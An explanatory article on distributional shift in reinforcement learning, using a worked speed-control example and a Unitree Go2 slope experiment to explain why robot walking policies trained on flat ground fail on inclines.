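# Distributional Shift in Reinforcement Learning: Why Robots Trained on Flat Ground Fall on Slopes

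## Policies, training conditions and what a slope changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that score well. Engineers use this method to teach legged robots to walk. A robot that practises on a level floor becomes tuned to level floors, so it may cross a room steadily and recover from a shove, but fall a few steps up a wheelchair ramp.

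The floor and the ramp differ only in the angle of the ground. Any such difference between training conditions and conditions in use is a distributional shift. Slopes are a convenient case to study because the physics of a tilted surface is simple. The questions are why a robot that keeps improving with practice on flat ground can still fall on a slope, and what a numerical measure of that risk would have to include.

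### The learning loop

A walking robot's controller runs in a loop, often tens of times a second. On each pass it receives an observation, which is a list of sensor readings, and outputs an action, such as a target position for each joint. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. After each action, the training program computes a reward. For walking, it typically adds points for keeping to the commanded speed and subtracts points for wasted energy, slipping feet and dangerous body motion. An episode lasts from a starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out, and the total reward over an episode is called the return.

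How a policy handles a slope depends heavily on what it observes. The humanoid controller in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) receives, among other inputs, the positions and velocities of 23 joints, the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and its previous action. None of these describes the ground ahead. A blind policy is a walking policy that senses the robot's body but not the terrain, like the one that drives the simulated wheeled robot in *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025). A ramp can affect a blind policy's actions only once the robot touches the ramp.

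Training tries to raise the return that the policy earns on average. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives this target, apart from an optional payoff for the final state, as

J(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards step by step, and E means the average over episodes. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count a little less; with γ = 1 the sum is the plain return. The average runs over everything that could happen in an episode, and the probability of any one course of events is a product:

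p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Each s is a state, which is the full physical situation at one step. Each a is an action, and the vertical bar means "given". The factors marked π come from the policy, and the rest come from the physics, except for the starting state, which the training program draws. Learning changes only π, but all the factors affect which states the policy visits, meaning the positions, speeds and contacts that occur when it runs.

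The simplest learning rule of this family works in batches. The program runs some episodes with the current policy, makes actions that preceded high returns more probable and those that preceded low returns less probable, then discards the batch and repeats. A large part of the method's appeal is that it needs no equations for the robot's physics. But every correction comes from states the policy visited under the training conditions, so the policy is never corrected for a stumble that didn't happen in training.

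Most of this practice takes place in a simulator, where, as *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) points out, experience is unlimited and failures do no damage, though the simulated motors and contacts never quite match the real ones. Someone therefore has to choose the simulated ground. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the word context for a setting of this kind, one that stays fixed within an episode but may differ between episodes. The angle of the ground fits that description. The training distribution is the range of conditions met in training, and how often each occurs, and what training raises is an average over it:

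J(π) = Σ p(c) · J(π, c)

where c is a context and p(c) is its share of the episodes. If all the ground is flat, p(c) is 1 for an angle of zero and 0 for every other angle, so performance at 10 degrees enters the sum with a weight of nothing. Suppose that two policies walk identically on the floor and that one of them could also climb. Their scores are equal, and nothing in the target favours the climber.

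### Distributional shift for an agent that acts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential statement of the problem, warned that a system trained on one distribution and used on another may perform badly and also wrongly assess its performance as good. Its example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that transcribed noisy ones incorrectly but with high confidence.

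A speech recogniser has no say in what people speak into it. A robot's own actions help to determine the states it meets next, so its data can change because the world changed or because its behaviour did. Ten years later Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found researchers still using the one term for several different mismatches: in whole trajectories, in visited states, or between a stored dataset and fresh experience. Their remedy is to define the shift at a single step of interaction. They write the joint probability of a state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r as five factors:

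p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A distributional shift occurs when this joint probability differs between two situations with the same policy parameters, which requires a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind its factors. A robot that reaches new states only because learning changed its policy parameters has not undergone a shift in this sense. Only the first state of an episode has its own mechanism, since each later state results from the previous step.

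| Part of the step | What it governs | Example of a change, for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | How an episode begins | The robot starts from a crouch instead of upright |
| Observation | How a state becomes sensor readings | A technician mounts the tilt sensor crooked |
| Policy implementation | How the learned policy becomes an executed action | Engineers round the network's numbers to fit a smaller chip |
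| Transition dynamics | Which state follows a given state and action | The robot carries a heavier load |
| Reward | The score for a given step | The operator doubles the penalty for energy use |

These kinds of shift are worth separating because robustness to one does not carry over to another. In benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues re-examine, noise in a simulated runner's observations cut its return by 84 percent, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it by 34 percent. They note that noise of equal nominal size need not be equally disruptive. They also distinguish changes that occur between training and use from changes that occur while the agent is still learning, and they devise a score for how well the agent recovers from the latter. A robot that finishes training on flat ground and then walks onto a ramp with its policy frozen faces a change between training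 and use.

### Where the slope enters

On level ground, a robot's weight presses straight into the floor. On a slope of angle α, part of the weight mg (mass times gravitational acceleration) pulls the robot downhill with a force of mg sin α, while mg cos α presses into the surface. The downhill pull is 17 percent of the weight at 10 degrees and 34 percent at 20 degrees. For a 30-kilogram robot on a 10-degree ramp, it is about 51 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram object. The pull lasts as long as the robot is on the ramp, unlike the brief shoves used in training. The foot also lands early when the robot walks uphill, because a 30-centimetre step on this ramp meets the surface about 5 centimetres higher than it would on the floor.

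On a slope, the same posture and joint commands lead to a different next state than on flat ground, so the slope changes the transition dynamics if the state covers only the robot's body. If the state also includes the shape of the ground, the same laws of motion hold everywhere and the slope is a different starting state. Wibowo and colleagues do not classify slopes, but they place a layout fixed from the start of the episode under the initial state, and friction or mass under the dynamics. The dynamics description is more useful for a blind policy, which receives no information about the ground.

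The slope also changes the typical sensor readings, even though the sensors work as before. On flat ground, a gravity reading 10 degrees off the body's upright axis usually means the robot is tipping. On a 10-degree ramp, a four-legged robot gets the same reading when it stands safely with its body parallel to the ground. A policy trained on flat ground may then make an unnecessary correction.

A shift can even be impossible to detect from readings alone. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored. It observes "left" 70 percent of the time in both situations, but in the second, "left" means the agent is on the right.

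To walk on a slope, a robot must do more than lean slightly while keeping its usual gait. *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026) notes that most locomotion formulations assume level ground, whereas studies of human movement treat slope walking as a specialised task with its own posture and joint coordination.

Some slopes, though, are too steep for any controller that relies on friction. Friction can resist a force along the surface only up to the friction coefficient μ times the force that presses foot and ground together. For a robot standing still, that gives

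mg sin α ≤ μ · mg cos α, and therefore tan α ≤ μ

The weight cancels, so making a robot lighter doesn't change the limit. With a coefficient of 0.6, the limit is about 31 degrees. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) trains humanoids with static friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6, which correspond to limits of about 17 and 58 degrees. Walking needs some margin below the limit, because speeding up uphill takes extra grip. The rule doesn't apply to robots that use claws or handholds. A robot whose motors are too weak may fail even on a slope below the limit. But if a robot whose feet have a coefficient of 0.6 falls on a dry 10-degree ramp, where the tangent is only 0.18, the cause is probably the controller rather than a lack of friction.

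### Too few samples, or too narrow a range

A policy overfits to its training conditions when it gains or keeps return there through behaviour that fails outside them. This can happen in two ways, which need different fixes.

An agent may train under the right conditions but see too few samples of them. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates each level from a numerical seed. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new level in every episode, then tested them all on unseen levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on unseen levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent that got a new level every episode saw about two million levels and did best. *Leveraging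 Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) repeated the experiment on a larger set of games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Training on more levels fixes this kind of overfitting, and simulators have since made the equivalent easy to generate for walking robots.

Flat-ground training goes wrong in another way, because its samples are unlimited but cover too narrow a range. A simulator can supply a billion steps on a level floor, all at an angle of zero. The 2021 survey gives examples involving friction and gravity. An agent trained with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1 has to extrapolate when the coefficient is 0.2, and more episodes between 0.5 and 1 do not change that. Similarly, more practice on a level floor makes the robot better at walking on flat ground, but it helps on a ramp only if the same way of walking happens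 to work there.

A policy trained only on flat ground sometimes fails on a slope. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an agent trained in a fixed or limited environment "inevitably overfits" to its dynamics. In its experiments on simulated bodies, a standard algorithm did well in the training environments and significantly worse in the test environments. But "inevitably" overstates the practical damage when the shift is small. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a small two-legged robot trained only on flat ground handled a 2.9-degree ramp, where the downhill pull is about 5 percent of the robot's weight.

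The usual way to address a narrow training range is domain randomization, which varies friction, mass, slope or other simulator settings between episodes. In the sum above, this spreads p(c) over many contexts in the hope that the real conditions will be among them or close by. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* traces the visual version to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. By 2019, a variant that widened the ranges as the policy improved had transferred a skill from a simulated hand to a physical Rubik's Cube. Domain randomization is now routine. The HoloMotion-1 set-up, for instance, randomizes friction, body mass, motor strength and the delay before an action takes effect, and includes rough ground and random pushes.

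According to Lee, randomization can be expected to make a policy robust only to systems within or near the variations represented in training, and a policy optimized for widely different conditions may move cautiously even in ordinary ones. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off in vehicle engineering, where a wider range of randomization covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative. Designers often make learning easier with a curriculum, a schedule that starts a legged robot on level ground and adds harder terrain as it improves. Lee advises checking that the final training distribution still covers the conditions of intended use.

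Even a policy trained on a range of conditions that includes slopes may fall on them, because training maximizes average reward. If one training episode in a hundred has a ramp, a policy that earns 100 on flat ground and 0 on the ramp averages 99, while a policy that earns 98 on both averages 98. Training that raises the average will select the first policy, even though it falls on the ramp.

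## How training on flat ground leaves a controller unable to climb: a worked example

When ramps are rare in training, averaging can hide a controller's failures on them. If training includes no ramps, a fall on one must come from what flat ground teaches the controller and what it leaves out. A walking robot has too many joints to show this clearly, so this example models only the robot's forward speed. The example and its numbers are made up for illustration.

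### A robot with one speed to control

The robot has mass m and moves in a straight line at speed v. Its motors push it forward with a force u, gravity pulls it downhill, and drag slows it in proportion to its speed:

m dv/dt = u − m g sin α − b v

The term m g sin α is the downhill pull on a slope of angle α, as before, and b sets the strength of the drag. The policy observes the speed and chooses the push by a simple rule:

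u = k₀ + k(v* − v)

The commanded speed is v*. The constant push is k₀, and the gain, k, sets how much harder the robot pushes for each unit its speed v falls below v*. Training adjusts k₀ and k. The reward at each moment is −(v* − v)², the negative of the squared speed error.

On flat ground the gravity term is zero, and a constant push of k₀ = b v* balances the drag at the commanded speed. If every episode starts at v*, the speed error stays zero, so k, which multiplies that error, has no effect. Policies with k = 0 and k = 90 therefore push equally hard, move equally fast and earn the same return, which is the highest possible.

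On a slope, the speed settles where the forces balance, and the remaining error is

v* − v = m g sin α / (b + k)

On a slope, the speed error depends on the gain k. Suppose the robot weighs 15 kilograms, b is 10 newtons per metre per second, and the commanded speed is 0.8 metres per second. With k = 0, the robot pushes with 8 newtons whatever its speed. A 5-degree slope pulls it back with 12.8 newtons, so it slows, stops and slides backwards, with a final error of 1.28 metres per second. With k = 90, the robot pushes harder as it slows, and the final error is only 0.13 metres per second. On a 20-degree slope, the error with k = 90 is 0.50 metres per second, so the robot still climbs at 0.30 metres per second.

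| Gain k | Speed on flat ground (m/s) | Speed at 5° | Speed at 10° | Speed at 20° | Angle at which climbing stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.48 | −1.76 | −4.23 | 3.1° |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.16 | −0.46 | 12.6° |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 32.9° |

The example leaves out feet, slipping and motor limits, but a similar loss of speed appears in a much more detailed simulation. In *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy*, Wang, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, on a level plane and then tested them on slopes in a second simulator. Their baseline policy managed slopes of up to 5 degrees for the ten-second test, but at 5 degrees it walked more slowly than commanded. They attribute the slowdown to the extra force needed to climb, which training on a level plane had not required.

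Their remedy was a second controller that recalculates the forces at the feet about 500 times a second and passes them to the joints. This raised the steepest slope the robot could handle to 13 degrees. Recalculating the forces resembles adjusting k₀ while the robot moves. In the example, a constant push of b v* + m g sin α would remove the error at any gain.

### What varied starts and noise add

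Flat ground can reward a higher gain if the episodes begin less perfectly. Suppose each episode starts with a speed error d. The error then decays as d·e^(−(b+k)t/m), and the squared error accumulated over a long episode is

d² m / (2(b + k))

For d = 0.4 metres per second, this cost is 0.12 with k = 0 and 0.012 with k = 90. Training now favours the higher gain, which also lets the robot climb slopes it was never trained on. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) used varied starting states in this way for simulated walkers. The incentive weakens quickly as k increases. Raising k from 0 to 10 lowers the cost by 0.06, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers it by about 0.001.

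Even with perfect starts, most training algorithms give a weak version of the same signal. They add random noise to the actions to try out alternatives, and the noise pushes the robot off its commanded speed. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 5 newtons and changes 50 times a second, raising k from 0 to 90 increases the return by about 0.014 over a ten-second episode, roughly an eighth of the increase with the varied starts. The signal weakens further if the noise shrinks during training. With perfect starts, every k gives exactly the same return only when there is no noise.

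Practice at recovering from disturbances seems to help a full walker less than the example suggests. Wang and colleagues trained all their policies with random pushes. These changed the baseline's speed by up to 1 metre per second, but it still could not handle slopes steeper than 5 degrees. A version trained with stronger pushes and a varying body mass reached 7 degrees. One likely reason is that a push is brief, while gravity pulls the robot downhill the whole time it is on a slope.

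A robot trained on flat ground can fall on a slope for at least four reasons. The training can fail to determine behaviour that would be useful on a slope, remove a safety margin, leave the policy unprepared for errors that compound, or use reward terms that assume level ground.

### Behaviour that training leaves undetermined

The free choice of k is a case of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform similarly on new data from the training distribution. Which model it returns can depend on details as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. The models may behave very differently under new conditions. Their evidence comes from image recognition,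 medicine and language processing, but the same thing can happen to a walking policy. On flat ground, speed errors stay small, so the policy's reaction to a large error hardly affects the return. The initial settings and chance therefore determine that reaction, and the robot first relies on it when it reaches a ramp.

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, prove a more general version of this result for linear controllers, which multiply the state by a table of adjustable numbers. When the starting states used in training do not cover every direction of the state space, infinitely many controllers reach the lowest possible training cost. In their analysis, training starts with a controller that outputs zero for every state. However long training continues, the output stays zero for any state at right angles to all the states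 met in training. Similarly, a gain that starts at zero in the worked example would stay at zero.

Their other results are more encouraging. In one system, the motion carries a single starting state through every direction in turn, so training from that state also teaches the controller much about other starting states. With five dimensions and 20 steps, the remaining error is at most about 10 percent of the error of a controller that outputs zero in the unseen directions. How much a policy learns about conditions outside its training set therefore depends on the range of states it passes through during training. These theorems cover new starting states under unchanged dynamics, so they apply to slopes only by analogy.

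Reinforcement learning runs that perform alike in training can perform differently in evaluation. Two runs in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), which trained on the same small goal-reaching task and differed only in their seed, had success rates of 0.39 and 0.40 in training but 0.67 and 0.43 in evaluation. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that policies with similar returns can differ in robustness and in how they fail. Their method cut the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude across 18 simulated control tasks. However, they define consistency over the states that the trained policies visit, so policies that agree closely on flat ground could still disagree on a ramp, or all fall there.

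D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the training objective conflicts with the behaviour people want. Structural failure should produce the same defect in every run, while underspecification should make the runs differ. An engineer can therefore train several policies with different seeds and test each on a ramp. If some climb and others fall, training has left behaviour on slopes undetermined. If they all fail, underspecification could still be the cause. In the worked example, if every run started with a gain near zero, every run would slide backwards, even though a climbing policy would have earned the same return in training.

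### Safety margin that costs reward

A stronger reaction costs nothing in the example so far, but real rewards usually charge for effort. Add a penalty of λ times the square of the extra push, k(v* − v), and keep the varied starts on flat ground. The total cost becomes

d² m (1 + λk²) / (2(b + k))

and it is lowest at

k = √(b² + 1/λ) − b

Training now has a single best gain, and a heavier effort penalty lowers both that gain and the steepest slope the robot can climb. With λ = 0.0001, the best gain is about 90 and the robot can climb slopes of up to 33 degrees. With λ = 0.001, the best gain is 23 and the limit is about 10 degrees. With λ = 0.01, the best gain is 4 and the limit is 4.4 degrees. The starting error d does not affect the best gain, so in this model, training with larger starting errors would not restore the robot's ability to climb steeper slopes.

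Part of a legged robot's margin is how high it lifts its feet. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Go2 with a reward for following the commanded velocity and a penalty for mechanical power, meaning torque times joint speed. The reward had no term for foot height. The policy also received a height map of the surrounding ground, and it lifted its feet 2.28 centimetres on flat terrain and 5.72 centimetres on uneven terrain. When trained without the power penalty, it lifted them high everywhere. The penalty evidently removes foot lift wherever the terrain does not require it, which includes all of a level floor.

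A robot that takes low steps can trip on a ramp. Halfway through a 30-centimetre step, a 10-degree ramp has risen 2.6 centimetres, so a foot that lifts 2.28 centimetres along a level path will hit it. The foot clears the ramp only if the body has already tilted with the slope, which raises the foot's whole path.

A blind policy cannot limit its extra effort to difficult ground. When Kordos and colleagues removed the height map but kept the power penalty, the average terrain level the policy reached on their difficulty scale fell from 3.1 to 1.4. The policy also began to hold one leg far in front of the body to detect the terrain by contact.

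The power penalty can help a robot on uneven ground when training includes varied terrain. On a physical course with two raised platforms and a 25 percent ramp down, the robot succeeded in four of five attempts with the penalty and in none of five without it. Kordos and colleagues suggest that the gait learned without the penalty was too sensitive to timing, because all the robot's feet were off the ground about a quarter of the time. They had trained their policies on stairs, slopes and rough ground, partly to keep the energy term from "overfitting to flat-ground motion". *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) likewise found that adding bumpy terrain to energy-saving training increased foot clearance and robustness. A controller trained with an effort penalty on flat ground alone lacks that extra clearance and robustness.

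Designers can also add a reward term for foot height. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), an open-source framework for training simulated robots, includes one that compares the height of a moving foot with a target. But a robot needs more than foot height to climb a slope. Wang and colleagues set the peak foot height in training to 8 centimetres, and their two ordinary policies still managed slopes of no more than 5 and 7 degrees.

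### Small errors that compound

The speed error in the worked example grows only to a fixed value, because both the drag and the gain oppose it. A body balanced on legs is less stable because, like a pole standing on its end, it tips faster the further it leans. For a mass on top of a light leg 0.8 metres long, an uncorrected lean of 1 degree grows to about 3 degrees in half a second and 17 degrees in one second.

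On flat ground, the policy corrects a small lean before it grows. On a ramp, a foot lands early and the body slows and tilts a little, which puts the sensor readings slightly outside the range covered in training. The policy's next action is then slightly wrong and moves the robot into a state even further from those in training. This repeats until no correction the policy makes can prevent a fall.

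The standard analysis of this process comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the policy has a small probability ε of making an error at each time step and never recovers from its first error, so that every remaining step is spoiled. In an episode of H steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εH²/2, compared with εH for a policy that recovers at once. For ten seconds of walking at 50 actions a second (H = 500), with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step, that is about 12.5 spoiled steps instead of 0.05.

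*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth with the square of H without further assumptions. In states it has never visited, the learner is "essentially forced to play an arbitrary policy", so underspecification is part of the reason errors compound. Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as joint commands are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs systems in which an error can grow by a factor of 17/16 at each step, or nearly 400 over about 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Both results concern worst cases, so they don't show how badly errors compound in a typical walking robot.

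The usual remedy in imitation learning is data aggregation, or DAgger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the method: engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the correct action in each state it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. Reinforcement learning already includes something similar, because the policy practises in the states that its own mistakes lead to. But training on flat ground protects it only against the kinds and sizes of error that occur there, and the steady downhill pull of a slope produces others.

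### Reward terms that assume level ground

Rewards for walking often include terms for good posture, and several published rewards define good posture relative to level ground. The reward terms in *MuJoCo Playground* include penalties on the squares of the torso's tilt and vertical speed. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models the reward for its four-legged robot on that framework. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) penalizes the same two quantities, and *MPC-Injection* (2026) lists a reward for a four-legged robot with two separate penalties for tilt.

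With the weights in *MPC-Injection*, a robot whose body is parallel to a ramp would lose roughly 0.08 points per step to the two tilt penalties at 10 degrees and 0.33 at 20 degrees. The same reward function gives at most 0.42 points per step for keeping the joints near their reference positions. Climbing also incurs a larger penalty on vertical speed than standing still does. At 0.8 metres per second on a 20-degree slope, the robot rises at 0.27 metres per second and loses 0.15 points per step at the weight used in *Bridge the Gap*.

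These terms can cause trouble even if the robot never receives a reward on a slope. On flat ground the penalty teaches the policy to level a tilted torso, and the policy continues to do this after training ends. To stay level while facing up a 10-degree ramp, a robot with 40 centimetres between its front and rear feet must keep its front legs about 7 centimetres shorter than its rear legs. At 20 degrees the difference is about 15 centimetres, which leaves less leg travel for stepping. Terms that reward a default joint pose may add to the problem. According to *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot needs to place its feet further forward than usual when walking downhill, to avoid falling, and further back when walking uphill.

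The obvious correction is to measure posture relative to the ground. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (2020) rewards a robot for matching its roll and pitch to those of the surface under it. *PointWalker* (2026) fits a plane to the terrain around the robot, penalizes tilt away from the plane's perpendicular, and trains on slopes of up to about 33 degrees. Balance measures need a similar correction. *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* notes that a balance measure defined on a horizontal plane becomes biased on a slope, and redefines it on the inclined surface under the standing foot. It adds that policies trained mainly to follow commands and stay upright can cross moderate slopes but may develop fragile gaits on steeper ones.

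A tilt penalty does not always prevent climbing. *Omnidirectional Humanoid Locomotion on Stairs via Unsafe Stepping Penalty* (2026) trains a humanoid on slopes of up to 23 degrees with a heavily weighted tilt penalty. A two-legged robot can keep its torso vertical while its ankles follow the slope, so it incurs little penalty. *UniPoint* (2026) deliberately keeps its humanoid's torso upright and corrects a different term, measuring the robot's speed along the slope instead of horizontally. The paper notes that on steep slopes an upright torso shifts the centre of mass relative to the support surface. Its physical tests went up to 20 degrees, although training in simulation went up to 31.

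Correcting the reward also cannot change what the policy learns until training includes slopes. On flat ground, a line perpendicular to the ground is vertical, so the corrected and uncorrected tilt penalties are equal at every step.

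## A four-legged robot on the side of an incline

According to the worked example, a robot can walk well on flat ground and still fail on a slope, and practice on slopes should prevent this. In October 2026, Naik and colleagues, most of them at the National Research Council Canada, published a test of both predictions on a physical robot. They wanted to persuade space engineers that reinforcement learning is fast and transfers reliably to hardware, so the slope test was one of several demonstrations.

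### Three ways of training the same robot

The robot was a Unitree Go2 with 12 motorized joints, and all its policies were blind. At each step, a policy received 45 numbers. Of these, 33 gave the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the angle and speed of every joint, and the commanded velocity. The other 12 were probably the policy's previous action, since Naik and colleagues adapted *MuJoCo Playground*, a framework that includes it in the observations. The policy output a target angle for each joint, which a simple controller converted into motor torque.

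They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. The simulator ran 8,192 copies of the robot at once. A run of 250 million steps took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, including three minutes to compile the program. Those steps equal about 58 days of walking at 50 actions a second, the rate at which *MuJoCo Playground* runs its walking policies on real robots. An episode ended after 1,000 steps or when the robot fell.

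Three policies went to the slope test, and they differed in what the simulator had varied.

| Policy | Ground in training | What varied in training | Result across the incline, ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrandomized | Flat | Nothing | Fell in nine |
| Friction-randomized | Flat | Friction (0.6 to 1.0), masses, lengths and centre of mass | Fell in some, crossed in others |
| Slope-trained | Flat, then slopes up to 20° | Slope angle, in stages | Crossed or stopped midway |

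The slope-trained policy spent its first 200 million steps on flat ground, followed by three stages of 50 million steps each. The first stage mixed angles of 0, 5 and 10 degrees, the second added 15 degrees and the third added 20. This policy therefore trained for 350 million steps, against 250 million for the friction-randomized one, and the extra practice was on slopes. If every angle within a stage was equally common, about 239 million of its steps were on flat ground and 111 million on slopes. Naik and colleagues estimate that an automated version of the schedule would take about 15 minutes, so training with slopes would take roughly four minutes longer than training without them.

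Only the ground differed between the flat and sloped simulations. The observations, actions and reward stayed the same, so the slope-trained policy learned to cross without any correction to the reward terms that assume level ground. The paper does not state whether the slope-trained policy also practised with varying friction and body properties. If it did, those variations may have helped, but the friction-randomized policy also trained with them and still fell in some trials.

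### The same gait on the level, different results on the slope

The tests took place indoors at Mission Control's *Moonyard*, a 30-by-20-metre test bed in Ottawa with imitation lunar terrain that staff can rearrange. *I drove a rover on a moon-like landscape*, a 2023 Space.com article, describes its simulated lunar soil as raked play sand. Each policy walked a full sequence of commands on a level stretch, and was then given the simpler command to walk forward across the side of an incline. Naik and colleagues alternated the policies at random so that gradual changes in the surface would not favour one of them.

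On the level stretch, all three policies performed about equally well, including the one trained without any variation. Across the incline, the robot with that policy fell in nine of ten trials, within a couple of seconds of stepping onto the slope. An engineer who had tested only on level sand would have had no reason to prefer one policy to another.

The robot met two changes at once on the incline, because the simulated ground was a plain, rigid surface and the real ground was sloping sand. In the level test, the unrandomized policy coped with sand, so sand alone was not enough to make the robot fall. Sand on a slope may be worse than either change alone, because it can slide away under the downhill feet, and this experiment cannot separate that effect from the tilt. The hardware doesn't explain the falls either, since the same robot crossed the same incline with the slope-trained policy.

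Walking across a slope is a different problem from walking up it, because gravity pulls the robot sideways, where its stance is narrower. A robot standing with its body parallel to the slope tips over its downhill feet when

tan α > w / (2h)

where w is the distance between the uphill and downhill feet and h is the height of the centre of mass above the ground. For a robot with its centre of mass 30 centimetres up, feet 40 centimetres apart lengthwise and 30 centimetres apart sideways, the limit is about 34 degrees facing uphill and 27 degrees facing across. Walking reduces both figures, because some of the feet are in the air. Naik and colleagues do not report the angle of their incline, so it is unclear how close the robot came to such a limit, or whether the angle lay within the 0 to 20 degrees of the slope training. They also tested only one direction of travel there. In separate outdoor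 trials, which they show on video without counts, the slope-trained policy crossed inclined planks and grassy hills.

### Sensing the tilt without a response to it

The unrandomized policy fell even though its observations contained the information it needed to stay upright. The gravity reading showed the tilt, and the rotation rate helped distinguish tipping over from standing on a slope, because a robot keeps rotating only when it is tipping over. All three policies received the same 45 numbers, and the slope-trained policy used them to stay upright.

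So the policies differed in how they used the readings. On flat ground, a robot's body is rarely both steady and steeply tilted, so training does little to shape how the policy responds to that combination. Any of the four routes to failure in the worked example could have caused the fall. Naik and colleagues recorded the robot's tilt over time, which shows that it fell but not which route led to the fall.

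Adding sensors therefore does not replace training in more conditions. A camera might help a robot anticipate a ramp, but a policy trained only on flat ground would have had no practice using images of ramps.

### Stopping halfway

The slope-trained policy never fell in its ten trials across the incline, but in some trials the robot stopped partway with its body tilted. Naik and colleagues do not report how many trials ended this way. Scoring trials only by falls would count these stops as successes, and scoring only by crossings would not distinguish them from falls. Stopping is much better than falling if someone can retrieve the robot, but on the Moon, a robot stranded on a crater wall may be as useless as one lying on its side.

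Naik and colleagues suggest that the robot may have learned in simulation to stop to avoid the penalty for falling. This is plausible, and stopping can earn more reward even without an explicit penalty, because a fall forfeits the rest of the episode. Suppose a robot on a slope has 500 steps left in its episode. It earns 1 point per step for walking at the commanded speed and 0.4 for standing still, and if it falls, it does so after 50 steps. Standing still earns 200 points, while walking earns 500 if the robot stays up and 50 if it falls, so stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a fall is above two thirds. These numbers are invented and ignore discounting. In *MuJoCo Playground*, losing the rest of the episode is probably the main deterrent, because the framework never lets the reward for a step go below zero, so a penalty applied at the moment of a fall can cancel at most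 that step's reward.

The chance of falling is probably that high only early in the slope training. But a robot that learns to stand still during that time gets little more practice walking on slopes, so it could keep standing still even after walking has become the better choice.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the same behaviour in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, where they trained a 90-centimetre humanoid on stepping stones and narrow beams. A policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and with only the usual reward for matching the commanded velocity, it never crossed. They added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command, so the robot could slow down on difficult ground and keep the bonus, but would lose it by stopping. Naik and colleagues did not try a similar change or train a policy without the fall penalty, so the cause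 of the stops on the incline remains a guess.

### Ten trials and one policy of each kind

Ten trials per policy are enough to establish the largest difference in this experiment. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automating robot training, lists 95 percent confidence intervals for every possible result of ten trials. The unrandomized policy's nine falls in ten are compatible with a true fall rate of 60 to 98 percent, and the slope-trained policy's zero falls in ten with a rate of 0 to 28 percent. These ranges are far from overlapping. If the two policies had been equally likely to fall, all nine falls would have come from the unrandomized one about once in 17,000 repetitions.

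The evidence for the friction-randomized policy on the incline is weaker. Naik and colleagues conclude that varying friction and body properties helped the robot generalize "slightly" to slopes it had never encountered, but they don't report how many times it fell. A difference of one fall would matter a good deal to that conclusion.

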